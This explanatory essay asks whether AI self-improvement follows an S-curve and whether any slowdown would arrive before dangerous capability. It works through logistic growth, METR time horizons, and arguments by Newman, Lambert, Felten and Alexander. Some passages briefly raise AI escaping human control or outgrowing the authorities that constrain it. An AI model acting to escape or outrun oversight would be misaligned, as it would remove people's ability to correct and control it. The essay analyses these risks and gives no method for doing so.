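# Whether the early part of an AI self-improvement S-curve looks exponential, and what that means for the timing of risk

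## What an S-curve is and how AI could improve itself

AI systems have become more capable year after year, and they now do part of the work of building their successors. This process cannot speed up forever. Computing power, data, money or the difficulty of further improvement will slow it at some point, and a chart of AI capability over a long enough period would then flatten into a stretched letter S. That slowdown offers little protection unless it comes before AI systems can do serious harm. The early part of an S-curve also looks nearly identical to growth that never slows, so a glance at the chart cannot show whether the slowdown will come in time.

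### Exponential and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth in proportion to what already exists. With y for the quantity, t for time and k for the growth rate, the equation is

dy/dt = ky

The left-hand side is the speed at which y rises, and that speed doubles when y doubles. The solution is y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting amount. The time y takes to double, called the doubling time, is constant. It equals ln 2 divided by k, so a quantity that grows at a continuous rate of 10% a day doubles about every seven days.

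Epidemics behave like this at first. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 100,000 have caught a new infection and that the total doubles every week. After five weeks the equation gives 3,200 cases. After ten weeks it gives 102,400, which is more people than the town has. The equation leaves out the fact that infected people keep meeting others who have already had the infection. Once 30% of the town has caught it, only 70% of contacts can produce a new case. Multiplying the growth by the share of people still uninfected gives the logistic equation:

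dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

L is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches and does not pass. In the town it is 100,000, on the simplifying assumption that everybody catches the infection once. The factor in brackets is the damping, meaning whatever reduces the growth rate as the level rises. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a paper on forecasting with S-curves (mathematicians call them sigmoids), write the damping more generally as H(y). It can be any factor that starts at 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 as y nears L. While y is small beside L, the factor is so close to 1 that the logistic equation is for practical purposes the exponential one. The town's case numbers show how long that lasts:

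| Week | Exponential growth | Logistic growth | Logistic total as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 800 | 794 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,104 | 3% |
| 7 | 12,800 | 11,358 | 11% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 50,618 | 51% |
| 13 | 819,200 | 89,131 | 89% |

In week five the two columns differ by 3%, which is less than the expected error in a count of cases. By week ten one column is twice the other.

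Dividing both sides of the logistic equation by y gives the growth rate at any moment, k(1 − y/L). At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 99% of its starting value, at 10% it is 90%, and at 50% it is 50%. The doubling time lengthens slowly as the growth rate falls. In the town, where cases at first double every 7 days, going from 1% to 2% of the ceiling takes 7.1 days, going from 10% to 20% takes 8.2 days, and going from 25% to 50% takes about 11 days, after which the total can never double again.

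The inflection point is the moment when an S-curve stops accelerating. On a logistic curve, this happens at half the ceiling, which the town reaches just before week ten. The percentage growth rate declines from the beginning, but the number of new cases per week rises until the inflection point and only then starts to fall. Someone who says that growth is "slowing" may mean either decline, and the two can start many weeks apart. On the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, the inflection point comes earlier, at about 37% of the ceiling.

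### The self-improvement loop

Capable AI systems could help produce more capable ones, much as cases in an epidemic produce more cases. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would need to make no further inventions after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes this passage. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would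 build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Good's argument depends on an unstated assumption that the improvements keep coming. For an explosion, each new machine must design a better one, and the gains must not shrink too fast. His reasoning gives grounds for thinking that this process could start, but it does not settle how big each step would be, how long it would take or where the sequence would end.

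People now also date the start of the loop much earlier than Good did. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the usual term, recursive self-improvement, for everything from research in which humans do almost all the work to research in which AI does all of it. He includes systems that modify their own files, systems that build entirely new ones, loops that only speed up progress by some multiple, and loops whose gains soon fade. On this definition, the loop has been running in a small way for years. His examples include AI that found better methods for training neural networks, AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and AI that writes some of the code for new AI systems.

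Partial automation of this sort is normal at the leading companies in late 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous AI work. Good's machine, which would be better than every human at every intellectual task, would come at the end of a long transition of this kind.

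Suppose each turn of the self-improvement loop raises capability by 20% and takes six months. Capability then doubles in a little under four turns, or just under two years, and goes on doubling at that pace, which is exponential growth in steps. If the gain per turn shrinks as capability rises, the steps trace out an S-curve. If the turns get shorter instead, growth can be super-exponential, meaning the doubling time keeps falling. Knowing that AI improvement forms a feedback loop is therefore not enough to predict which of these shapes it will follow.

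Ord suggests two different reasons self-improvement might slow. A system may run out of room for improvement as it nears an optimum, such as the most intelligence that a given amount of computing power can support. Or its growing size and complexity may hold it back, in which case progress could stall well short of any such optimum. The distinction matters for safety because the second kind of limit could be far below what the laws of physics allow. It could also be specific to one design, and a better design would escape it.

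### Takeoff and the time horizon

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A "fast" takeoff might last weeks or months, a slow one many years. People define the start and end of takeoff differently, so two predictions of "a few years" may cover different stages of progress. Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of AI progress, measures takeoff over an earlier stage, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Newman reported Davidson's estimates in the comments on his sceptical essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). The median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5. Davidson guessed that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than another year.

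To place present systems on any curve, one needs a measure of capability, and the one that figures most in this debate is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The procedure has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead.
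2. It runs the AI model on the same tasks, normally six times each.
3. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each human task length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%. Some analyses use 80% instead, which gives a shorter horizon.

The curve in the third step is also logistic, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer and is unrelated to whether AI progress over time follows an S-curve.

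A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. On tasks it completes, a model is typically several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This does not mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs in the economy, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can mark. Horizons in other fields can be very different. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put those for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower.

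METR also warned that the measure was unreliable above 16 hours with the tasks it had. In November 2026, it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the units used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess, where computer players have gained rating points at a roughly constant pace. Because the rating scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether there is a ceiling also depends on the scale. A system's rate of correct answers cannot exceed 100%, but the average time it runs between mistakes has no upper bound and approaches infinity as the rate of correct answers approaches 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon resembles the time between mistakes.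 Even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection, and such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. A claim that AI is "at 5% of the ceiling" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the measure.

### Present level, danger level and ceiling

Whether an eventual slowdown protects anyone depends on three points on a scale of AI capability: the present level, the ceiling, and the danger level, at which a given harm becomes possible. The danger level differs between harms. For example, an AI system might be able to help a criminal break into a company's network without being able to escape human control. A chart in Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) shows one curve that crosses a horizontal line marked "High", which serves as a danger level, and another that flattens out below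 it.

If the ceiling lies below the danger level for some harm, AI never becomes able to cause that harm, however steep the curve looks today. If present systems have already passed the danger level, a later slowdown comes too late to prevent the capability. Most of the argument is about harms whose danger level lies between present systems and the ceiling, where the effect of a slowdown depends on how close the danger level is to each. On a logistic curve, capability reaches 10% of the ceiling with 90% of its original growth rate, so a danger level there would be reached before growth had slowed much. At 95% of the ceiling, only 5% of that rate remains, and society would have had a long and visible slowdown in which to prepare.

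People disagree about the order of the three levels and the distances between them, not about whether there is a ceiling. Alexander, who thinks the S-curve offers little reassurance, grants that no process can grow forever. Ord reports a general expectation that self-improvement will level off. Newman, who doubts that an explosion will happen, accepts an S-curve in the long run. So does the reader who replied to him that a limit reached around 2200 is no help if AI has wiped out humanity by 2045. The forum post *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* adds that long-run growth often consists of many S-curves stacked on top of each other, as a new method takes over when an old one levels off. So people can agree that today's methods will level off but disagree about whether the next method will carry progress past the danger level.

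## The case that progress will slow before it becomes dangerous

People who expect AI progress to slow before it becomes dangerous generally accept that AI can help improve AI. They argue that each improvement will take more effort than the last, so this help will never lead to an explosion. Steve Newman made this argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). Newman is a programmer who was a technical founder of eight software start-ups, one of which became Google Docs, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Steve Newman* (2026).

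### Feedback that returns less than it costs

Newman begins with a deliberately silly parable. The owner of a small manufacturing company spends an inheritance on engineers, who find better techniques. The techniques raise profits, the profits pay for more engineers, and within half a century the company makes everything on Earth and has colonies on other planets. Real companies routinely put profits into research, and none has taken over the world, because a dollar of research can return less than a dollar. For example, a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets might pay $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. It would save $300,000 a year and need more than 16 years to recover its money, so it would have nothing left for a bigger round of research.

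If every dollar of research returns 60 cents for further research, one dollar leads to 60 cents, then 36, then about 22, and the whole series adds up to $2.50. The feedback more than doubles the effect of the original dollar, but it dies out. If every dollar returned $1.10, the series would grow without limit. Newman says in the version of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* posted on the forum LessWrong that the AI loop "might converge rather than diverge", as in the 60-cent case.

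Newman has several reasons for expecting AI research to end up on the low side of that line. Training on text written by people is unlikely to take a model far beyond human ability. Intelligence may also have a limit, if the number of facts to keep in mind and the subtlety of their connections grow too fast. And the easy discoveries come first. He illustrates this with Wright's law, a pattern found in aircraft production, where every doubling of the total number built cut the labour per aircraft by about 20%. The 2,000th aircraft took about 20% less labour than the 1,000th, but the next 20% saving came only with the 4,000th.

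Newman grants that AI could supply a huge research workforce. He roughly estimates that automating half of the tasks in AI research is like doubling the staff, automating 90% is like multiplying it by ten, and automating everything is like multiplying it by a hundred. But these virtual researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He could imagine progress running at twice its former pace for several years, or AI's help only keeping the old pace going a bit longer.

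This argument covers the period in which AI approaches the level of the best human researchers. Newman was much less sure about what happens after that. He thought AI well above that level might conceivably set off rapid acceleration within months or years, but found it equally conceivable that the growing difficulty of further progress would prevent this.

His most specific forecast was that generative AI would flatten out "at something well short of superhuman AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can). He expected rapid progress to resume only when developers found ways to add abilities such as memory and iterative exploration, which might mean abandoning large language models. This forecast is hard to judge. Models now work through problems in long chains of reasoning and act as agents on multi-step tasks, which looks a good deal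 like iterative exploration. But developers got there by extending language models, so the result could count as either the old curve continuing or a new one starting.

### What Newman has written since

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Newman described the slowest and fastest courses of AI progress he could defend. In the slow one, AI only doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs, and by 2035 it has had no earth-shaking impact. In the fast one, AI supplies most of the innovation in AI research and progress accelerates. Even in the fast scenario, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without a run of lucky breakthroughs. His definition of AGI was demanding, requiring that AI be able to replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity.

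In November 2025, Newman's *Hyperproductivity* described small teams of programmers who use AI tools to improve their own AI tools and say their productivity keeps climbing. Newman had believed full automation of software engineering was years away, and he now called his confidence "shaken, but not yet broken". The teams he knew of worked on small, new projects, whereas most programmers maintain large, old ones. The teams had also picked tasks that suited their tools, and they may have been exceptional. Still, he thought an intelligence explosion could plausibly first appear in this form, inside the leading AI companies.

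He goes further in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a later essay in his newsletter, Second Thoughts. He sees a strong case that within 50 years, and "conceivably much, much less", people will create AI with an impact comparable to the emergence of our species. He also says none of this is imminent.

Newman now puts much more weight on how far AI could eventually go, though he still expects it to take longer than many in the field do. In these three essays, he does not withdraw his 2023 point that feedback can fizzle out. But his views are no longer good evidence for the claim that AI will stop short of a dangerous level, and even in 2023 he expected a series of S-curves rather than a single one.

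The 2023 essay also named four things to watch:

1. **Progress compared with research spending.** If capabilities keep rising only because spending rises exponentially, that counts against a takeoff, since spending must level off at some point.
2. **The level of work AI does in AI research.** In 2023 this was mostly routine coding. Better training algorithms or whole new network designs would be a necessary sign of takeoff, though not a sufficient one.
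3. **Dependence on training data made by humans.** Self-improvement cannot have a large effect while this lasts.
4. **Progress compared with running costs.** The loop works best if AI researchers are much cheaper than human ones.

Most of the constraints that could slow AI progress have eased, which favours takeoff. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the leading models are beginning to automate research and make original discoveries, although people still choose the research goals and check the results. On training data, Newman's 2025 discussion of timelines attributes OpenAI's reasoning models to training on machine-generated chains of thought. Newman also wrote that the price of running AI was falling tenfold or more each year, though some of the teams he described still spent thousands of dollars a day.

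Second Thoughts puts annual AI spending at about 15 times the peak of the Apollo programme. By Newman's test, progress that depends on budgets of this size is evidence against a self-sustaining loop. But it is weak evidence about danger, because a capability is just as harmful whether developers reach it by spending heavily or AI reaches it by improving itself.

### Limits on the inputs

Another sceptical argument, also from 2023, is that a single constraint would be enough to slow exponential growth in AI. Progress depends on computing power, better algorithms, training data and new scientific knowledge, among other things, and any of these could become the constraint. So could the fact that AI has to act in a world nobody can predict very far ahead.

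Gains in software can shrink over time, as they did with sorting algorithms. The big improvement came between bubble sort in 1956 and quicksort in 1959, and later methods such as Timsort, from 2002, were only slightly better. Science is also limited by the need to test ideas in the real world. Programs that play Go or chess can learn from millions of simulated games because the simulation captures the whole game, but a simulation of a laboratory or a street contains only what its designers already know. Even an AI a thousand times smarter than a person would lack the complete data needed to forecast the weather weeks ahead. Proponents of this view conclude that AI will level off around the ability of a very intelligent person with all of human knowledge in mind.

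Each constraint may well be real, but the last step is weak because together they do not place the ceiling near human level. Where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, a model can learn from its own attempts, as the game-playing programs did. Slow experiments are a better reason to expect delay in fields such as drug development. Unpredictability also limits an AI's human opponents, so the AI would only have to predict somewhat better than they do to beat them. Even a system at the proposed ceiling could be dangerous, since a developer could run many copies of it at once.

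### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. He called this the "complexity brake". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes a summary of the idea in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). The summary's evidence is that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since.

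The patent figures support this view by suggesting that invention gets harder, though patents are a crude measure of invention. But returns per person were falling while people invented aircraft, antibiotics, computers and nuclear weapons, so falling returns can accompany enormous change, some of it very dangerous.

Lambert's own argument is more specific to how companies build language models. He says runaway self-improvement requires a closed loop, bigger gains from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency as the process runs. He expects friction to prevent all three and thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

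The friction arises partly because AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents are good at improving a single metric, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert remembers the excitement during his PhD, between 2017 and 2022, around AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of machine-learning models, but it never changed his job. Reed (2026) makes the related claim in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

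Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents side by side. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. He compares this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest cannot, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

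With p at 90%, ten workers make the job 5.3 times faster and a hundred make it 9.2 times faster. No number of workers can make it more than ten times faster, because the undivided tenth still takes as long as before. In Lambert's view, that remainder is the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Company politics also slows progress, though less, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

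The cap in Amdahl's law depends entirely on the share of work that AI hasn't automated. If AI took over nine-tenths of that share, p would rise from 90% to 99% and the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. Lambert's case therefore depends on human judgement staying hard to automate. He thinks it will because there is no obvious way to take the next step after routine research. That step would require agents that work together by the thousand or discover a new approach themselves. He has seen several rapid advances in language models, each from a different method, and he warns that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential".

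Lambert argues against a fast takeoff, but he still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. He thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers, which many people would call AGI. A reader commented on Interconnects that "lossy" is the wrong word, since the essay mostly describes bottlenecks. The distinction matters for forecasting because a process that loses something on every turn fades gradually, while a bottleneck can hold progress back for years and then clear.

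### If returns are logarithmic

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, gave the argument a mathematical form in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, the Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton. Let I stand for the intelligence of a machine. If machines improve their successors in proportion to their own intelligence, then dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth. Felten asks what happens if the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence:

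dI/dt = c log I

Logarithms grow slowly. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1, and that of 10,000 is 4. Under Felten's equation, a machine at level 10,000 therefore improves only four times as fast as a machine at level 10, compared with a thousand times as fast under the exponential equation.

Rearranging the equation shows that each small gain dI takes time dI/(c log I). Because log I hardly changes over most of the climb, the total time T needed to reach a high level I is roughly I/(c log I), so I is roughly cT log I. For large values, the ratio of log I to log T is close to 1, so intelligence grows roughly in proportion to T log T. Going from T = 100 to T = 200 multiplies T log T by 2.3. Over the same period, a straight line through zero would double, and an exponential that doubles every ten units would grow about a thousandfold. Felten's curve has no ceiling, so it is not an S-curve, but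 its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

This result depends on the assumption that the rate of improvement grows with the logarithm of intelligence. If it grew with the square root instead, doubling the time would roughly quadruple intelligence. Felten's evidence for the logarithm comes from chess. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, yet the Elo ratings of chess programs rose only linearly. (A player rated 100 Elo points above another can expect to score about 64%.) He finds it "very plausible" that designing machines resembles chess in this respect, but admits that "we can't know for sure".

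The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions with too little support. According to a summary of the paper, he draws on work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential gains in hardware produced linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

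These examples show that a task can need ever more computing power for equal steps in performance, but not how much better a smarter designer is at designing, which is the quantity in Felten's equation. The straight line also depends on the choice of scale. Measured by the odds of winning, as in Ord's chess example, the historical gain of 50 Elo points a year is exponential growth of about a third a year. In a follow-up post, CITP defends Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the AI debate and use evenly spaced bands of it to classify human players. That makes it a reasonable scale for chess skill, but does not establish which scale applies to research. In another post in the series, on Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten concedes that a better solution to one task may make other tasks easier and multiply the gain.

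Chess also counts against the hope that slow growth will keep machines below a dangerous level. Chess programs improved in a straight line towards a real ceiling, and they passed every human on the way. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten put the rating of DeepMind's AlphaZero at around 3,500 and cited an estimate that it would score about 36% against a perfect player, which puts perfect play near 3,600. The best human ratings are a little below 2,900. If the human and computer rating scales are roughly comparable, a world champion would score less than 2% against perfect play.

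### Where the analogies levelled off

Much of the sceptical case rests on precedent. The boldest version is From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, which argues that the probability of runaway self-improvement is far below 0.01% because every research field in history has met diminishing returns. Precedent cannot support a number that small. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, if n cases have occurred without an exception, the chance that the next one will be an exception is about 1 in n + 2. Reaching 0.01% would therefore take about 10,000 independent and comparable fields. Past fields are also imperfect comparisons for self-improving AI, because the field's own products did not do most of the research in any of them.

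Newman's precedents are more modest. Teachers train other teachers, better chips run better chip-design software, and evolution improves the mechanisms of evolution, but all of these loops leveled off or stayed gradual. The question for safety is how much each had changed before leveling off.

Evolution produced humans, who now decide whether many other species survive, without ever producing a biological singularity. Teaching let people accumulate knowledge, even though it did not make each generation more brilliant than the last. Newman himself later wrote in Second Thoughts that our species became important when it could advance through culture instead of genes. Another of his 2023 examples, an invasive species, stops spreading only when it has covered all the territory available to it, which is too late for the native species. Chips are a more disputed case. Felten counts a roughly ten-billion-fold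 improvement in computing power and says that it changed society only gradually, without altering the nature of human life. But that improvement also made today's AI possible.

Newman's broadest precedent is that the Earth still exists, so no feedback process in billions of years has gone completely out of control. The planet's survival is far too weak a test of safety, because a process could kill every human and leave the Earth intact. The precedent also reflects a selection effect, since nobody would be around to record a process that had destroyed the Earth.

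His later essay is a better guide to such cases because it shows how a small change in the rate of return can make the difference between a loop that fails and one that transforms everything. A virus that infects 0.9 new people per case dies out, while one that infects 1.1 can spread through a population. Early farming mattered little until it fed a tribe better than hunting and gathering did. A long history of failed loops is therefore weak evidence about a loop whose rate of return is rising.

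Companies are the strongest precedent for the sceptics. They reinvest, improve their own methods and hire better people as they grow, yet even Apple and Google have levelled off at a size where governments can still tax and regulate them. But much of the resistance companies meet comes from competitors, customers and courts. An AI system would meet similar resistance only if its rivals and the authorities were still strong enough to constrain it.

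## The case that the ceiling is too far away to help

A LessWrong reader of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* accepted nearly everything the sceptics say about S-curves. The reader agreed with Newman that AI will at some point be close to perfect, or that the remaining improvements will not be worth making. But if AI is still near the bottom of its curve, that limit comes too late to help, as in the reader's example of a limit in 2200 and a catastrophe in 2045.

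The two dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, but the logistic equation shows how little the later one could matter. Suppose AI capability doubles every ten years at first and reaches 99% of its ceiling in 2200. In 2045 it would be at 0.2% of the ceiling and still growing at 99.8% of its original rate. Faster doubling would push the slowdown even closer to 2200. The ceiling would noticeably slow growth by 2045 only if capability doubled very slowly. With a doubling every 20 years, capability would be at about 32% of the ceiling by then, and its growth rate would have fallen by about a third.

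In the same exchange, Newman gave another example of feedback that dies out. Ten million copies of a model with an IQ of 180 might design a successor with an IQ of 190, which might design one with 195, and so on towards 200. But on the usual IQ scale fewer than one person in 70 billion would score 200, so even this loop would level off at a higher IQ than anyone alive has. Another commenter thought it much easier to defend the claim that feedback loops have a cap than the claim that AI will reach its cap before it can do catastrophic harm. An AI that had stopped improving could still help someone create a plague, which would spread by its own feedback loop.

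The reader's argument holds only if AI is near the bottom of its curve, which the argument does not show. In 2023, a commenter who had worked at OpenAI guessed that once AI was as good as the company's own staff, algorithms could still improve by several factors of ten. In his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander tries to make the case without knowing where the ceiling is.

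### Slowdowns that forecasters expected too early

Alexander is annoyed by people who answer every chart of AI progress by saying that all exponentials become sigmoids. He agrees that they do, but says this fact can't be used to predict when. He lists cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off, but it continued.

One of Alexander's examples is birth rates. In countries where they are falling, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that the decline would soon ease, but it has continued. Alexander accepts that birth rates must flatten out eventually, and he thinks South Korea's may have done so in 2025. He also cites solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (which Alexander attributes to a "World Energy Organization") showed new installations levelling off, but they kept growing. His leading example is a Wharton team that fitted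 S-curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026. The next model's time horizon was well above the team's forecast.

Alexander uses air speed as an example of a trend that did level off. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, as engineers replaced each type when it neared its limits. It then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber's wing, flew about twice as fast in 1967, so physics did not set that limit. In Alexander's view, people can foresee a bend if they understand what drives the trend. He thinks a good engineer could have worked out where ramjets would stop, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would fund a successor.

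Alexander picked his failed forecasts because they failed, so they cannot show how often forecasts of a slowdown are wrong. Trends that did level off are easy to find. The price of nails fell by about 90% over a century and a half, then stopped falling in the mid-twentieth century. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and stalled in the 2000s, although total computing power kept growing. The solar case is also weaker than the number of wrong forecasts suggests. They came from one agency using similar methods every year, so they are closer to one mistake than twenty, and the agency describes its figures as scenarios under given policies, not predictions.

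Alexander's cases show that experts can expect a slowdown every year for many years and be wrong each time, so the feeling that a trend has gone on too long is poor evidence that it is about to end. He does not measure how common this mistake is. A fair test would collect every forecast of a slowdown from some period, including the accurate ones, and count how many came too early.

### Lindy's law

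Alexander prefers to predict a bend by modelling the process behind it. For an epidemic, this means knowing how fast the infection spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are still susceptible. AI forecasters know what data centres cost to build, but they are less sure how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. Nobody fully understands why models improve so regularly with more computing power.

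Alexander recommends that anyone without a model use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Researchers who search for signs of alien technology have also used it, because they have almost no data on how long such technology lasts. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) cites Ord's point that many mechanisms produce this pattern, which makes the law a useful guide when people know little about lifespans.

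The calculation is short. Suppose a trend has lasted a years so far and will last T years in all, and that someone looks at it at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next x years if T is less than a + x, which means that the share already passed is more than a/(a + x). The chance of this is

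x / (a + x)

Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted ten minutes ago and the other 100,000 years ago. The formula gives the first an 86% chance of erupting again within the next hour, and the second a chance of about one in 880 million.

People commonly date the era of AI scaling from 2019, so in 2026 it was about seven years old. Its chance of ending within two years was therefore 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The chance reaches 50% at seven more years, so the claim that the trend should last as long again refers to the median. The mean is infinite because a few trends in this model last enormously long. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) notes the same feature in similar distributions.

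The forecast for a seven-year-old trend is extremely imprecise, with a 90% range for how much longer it will last that runs from about four months to 133 years. The result is also less worrying the further away the danger is. Lindy's law gives a 78% chance that the trend lasts long enough to reach a danger level two years away at AI's present pace, but only a 41% chance if that level is ten years away. The law is therefore a good reason not to feel sure that progress is about to stop, but it gives no grounds for confidence that the present trend will carry AI to a distant danger level.

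The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to ask how long a trend will last after it has become famous, and many trends are most famous near their peak. If that is true of AI, the formula underestimates the chance that the trend will end soon.

### When the trend began

The 22% figure depends on counting from 2019, which Alexander admits is a somewhat arbitrary choice. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests starting from April 2024 instead. It found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale, began to rise almost twice as fast that month. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rise at roughly 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. Growth in METR's time horizon similarly sped up by 40% in October 2024.

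By May 2026, the faster trend on Epoch's index was 25 months old, so Lindy's law gave it a 49% chance of ending within two years. Other starting dates give other answers:

| Trend counted from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth on Epoch's index, April 2024 | 2.1 years | 49% |
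| Faster growth of METR's time horizon, October 2024 | 1.6 years | 56% |

There is a good argument for the later dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves on four measures of progress. On three of them, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before they answer) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep, which looks more like a new trend than a continuation of the old one. But Epoch warns that its index is very uncertain for the years before 2023, so the old pace is less certain than the new one.

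Lindy's law is about when a trend changes, and a trend can change by speeding up, as the previous one did in April 2024. So none of these percentages is the chance that AI will stop improving. Even if the newer trend ended in a slowdown, progress might only fall back to its former pace of about 8 points a year, which would delay a dangerous capability without preventing it.

The trend may have changed again since Alexander wrote. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If that marks a new trend that is six months old, Lindy's law gives an 80% chance that it will end within two years. Choosing between 11% and 80% requires deciding which changes in AI research matter most, and the law is supposed to work without that kind of understanding.

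### Growth that needs ever more money

Lindy's law also assumes that a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages. In the formula, the chance that it ends in the coming year falls from about one in eight at seven years to one in fifteen at fourteen. If the chance were the same every year, a trend's age would not help predict how long it had left. For a trend that uses up a limited supply, the chance would rise with age, as the chance of dying does for people.

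AI progress has depended on exponentially growing spending, and the supply of money is limited. Quarterly data-centre revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, grew about fifteenfold in three years. Another three years at that pace would bring it to 225 times its starting level, and few people expect customers to have that much to spend. Alexander recommends the rule for people in a state of ignorance, and anyone who knows about this limit is not in that state.

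Lindy's law is relevant to this objection because it has had two opposite versions. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss show business. In a 1964 article, Albert Goldman reported their belief that a comedian has a fixed amount of material, so one who appears on television every week will soon be finished. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot later reversed this, so that a long run of past appearances predicted a long run of future ones. The question for AI is whether rapid progress uses up a fixed supply of possible improvements, as in Goldman's version, or whether a long run of progress predicts more of it, as in Mandelbrot's.

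In his essay, Alexander replies to the point about spending. He argues that anyone who expects a lack of money to stop growth is no longer treating AI as a mystery. They should therefore project the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and say where existing work such as the AI Futures Timeline Model goes wrong. (Alexander is not a neutral judge of that model, because he worked with its developers on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.) He says that forecasters who study these inputs think companies can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. After that, self-improvement might or might not speed up progress.

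This is a fair demand, but someone who says that AI will reach a dangerous level by a certain date needs a model as much as someone who says it never will. The spending argument makes a slowdown within several years more likely than Lindy's law alone would suggest. It does not show that the slowdown would come before AI reaches that level, and companies have needed rapidly growing budgets throughout the years when AI improved fastest.

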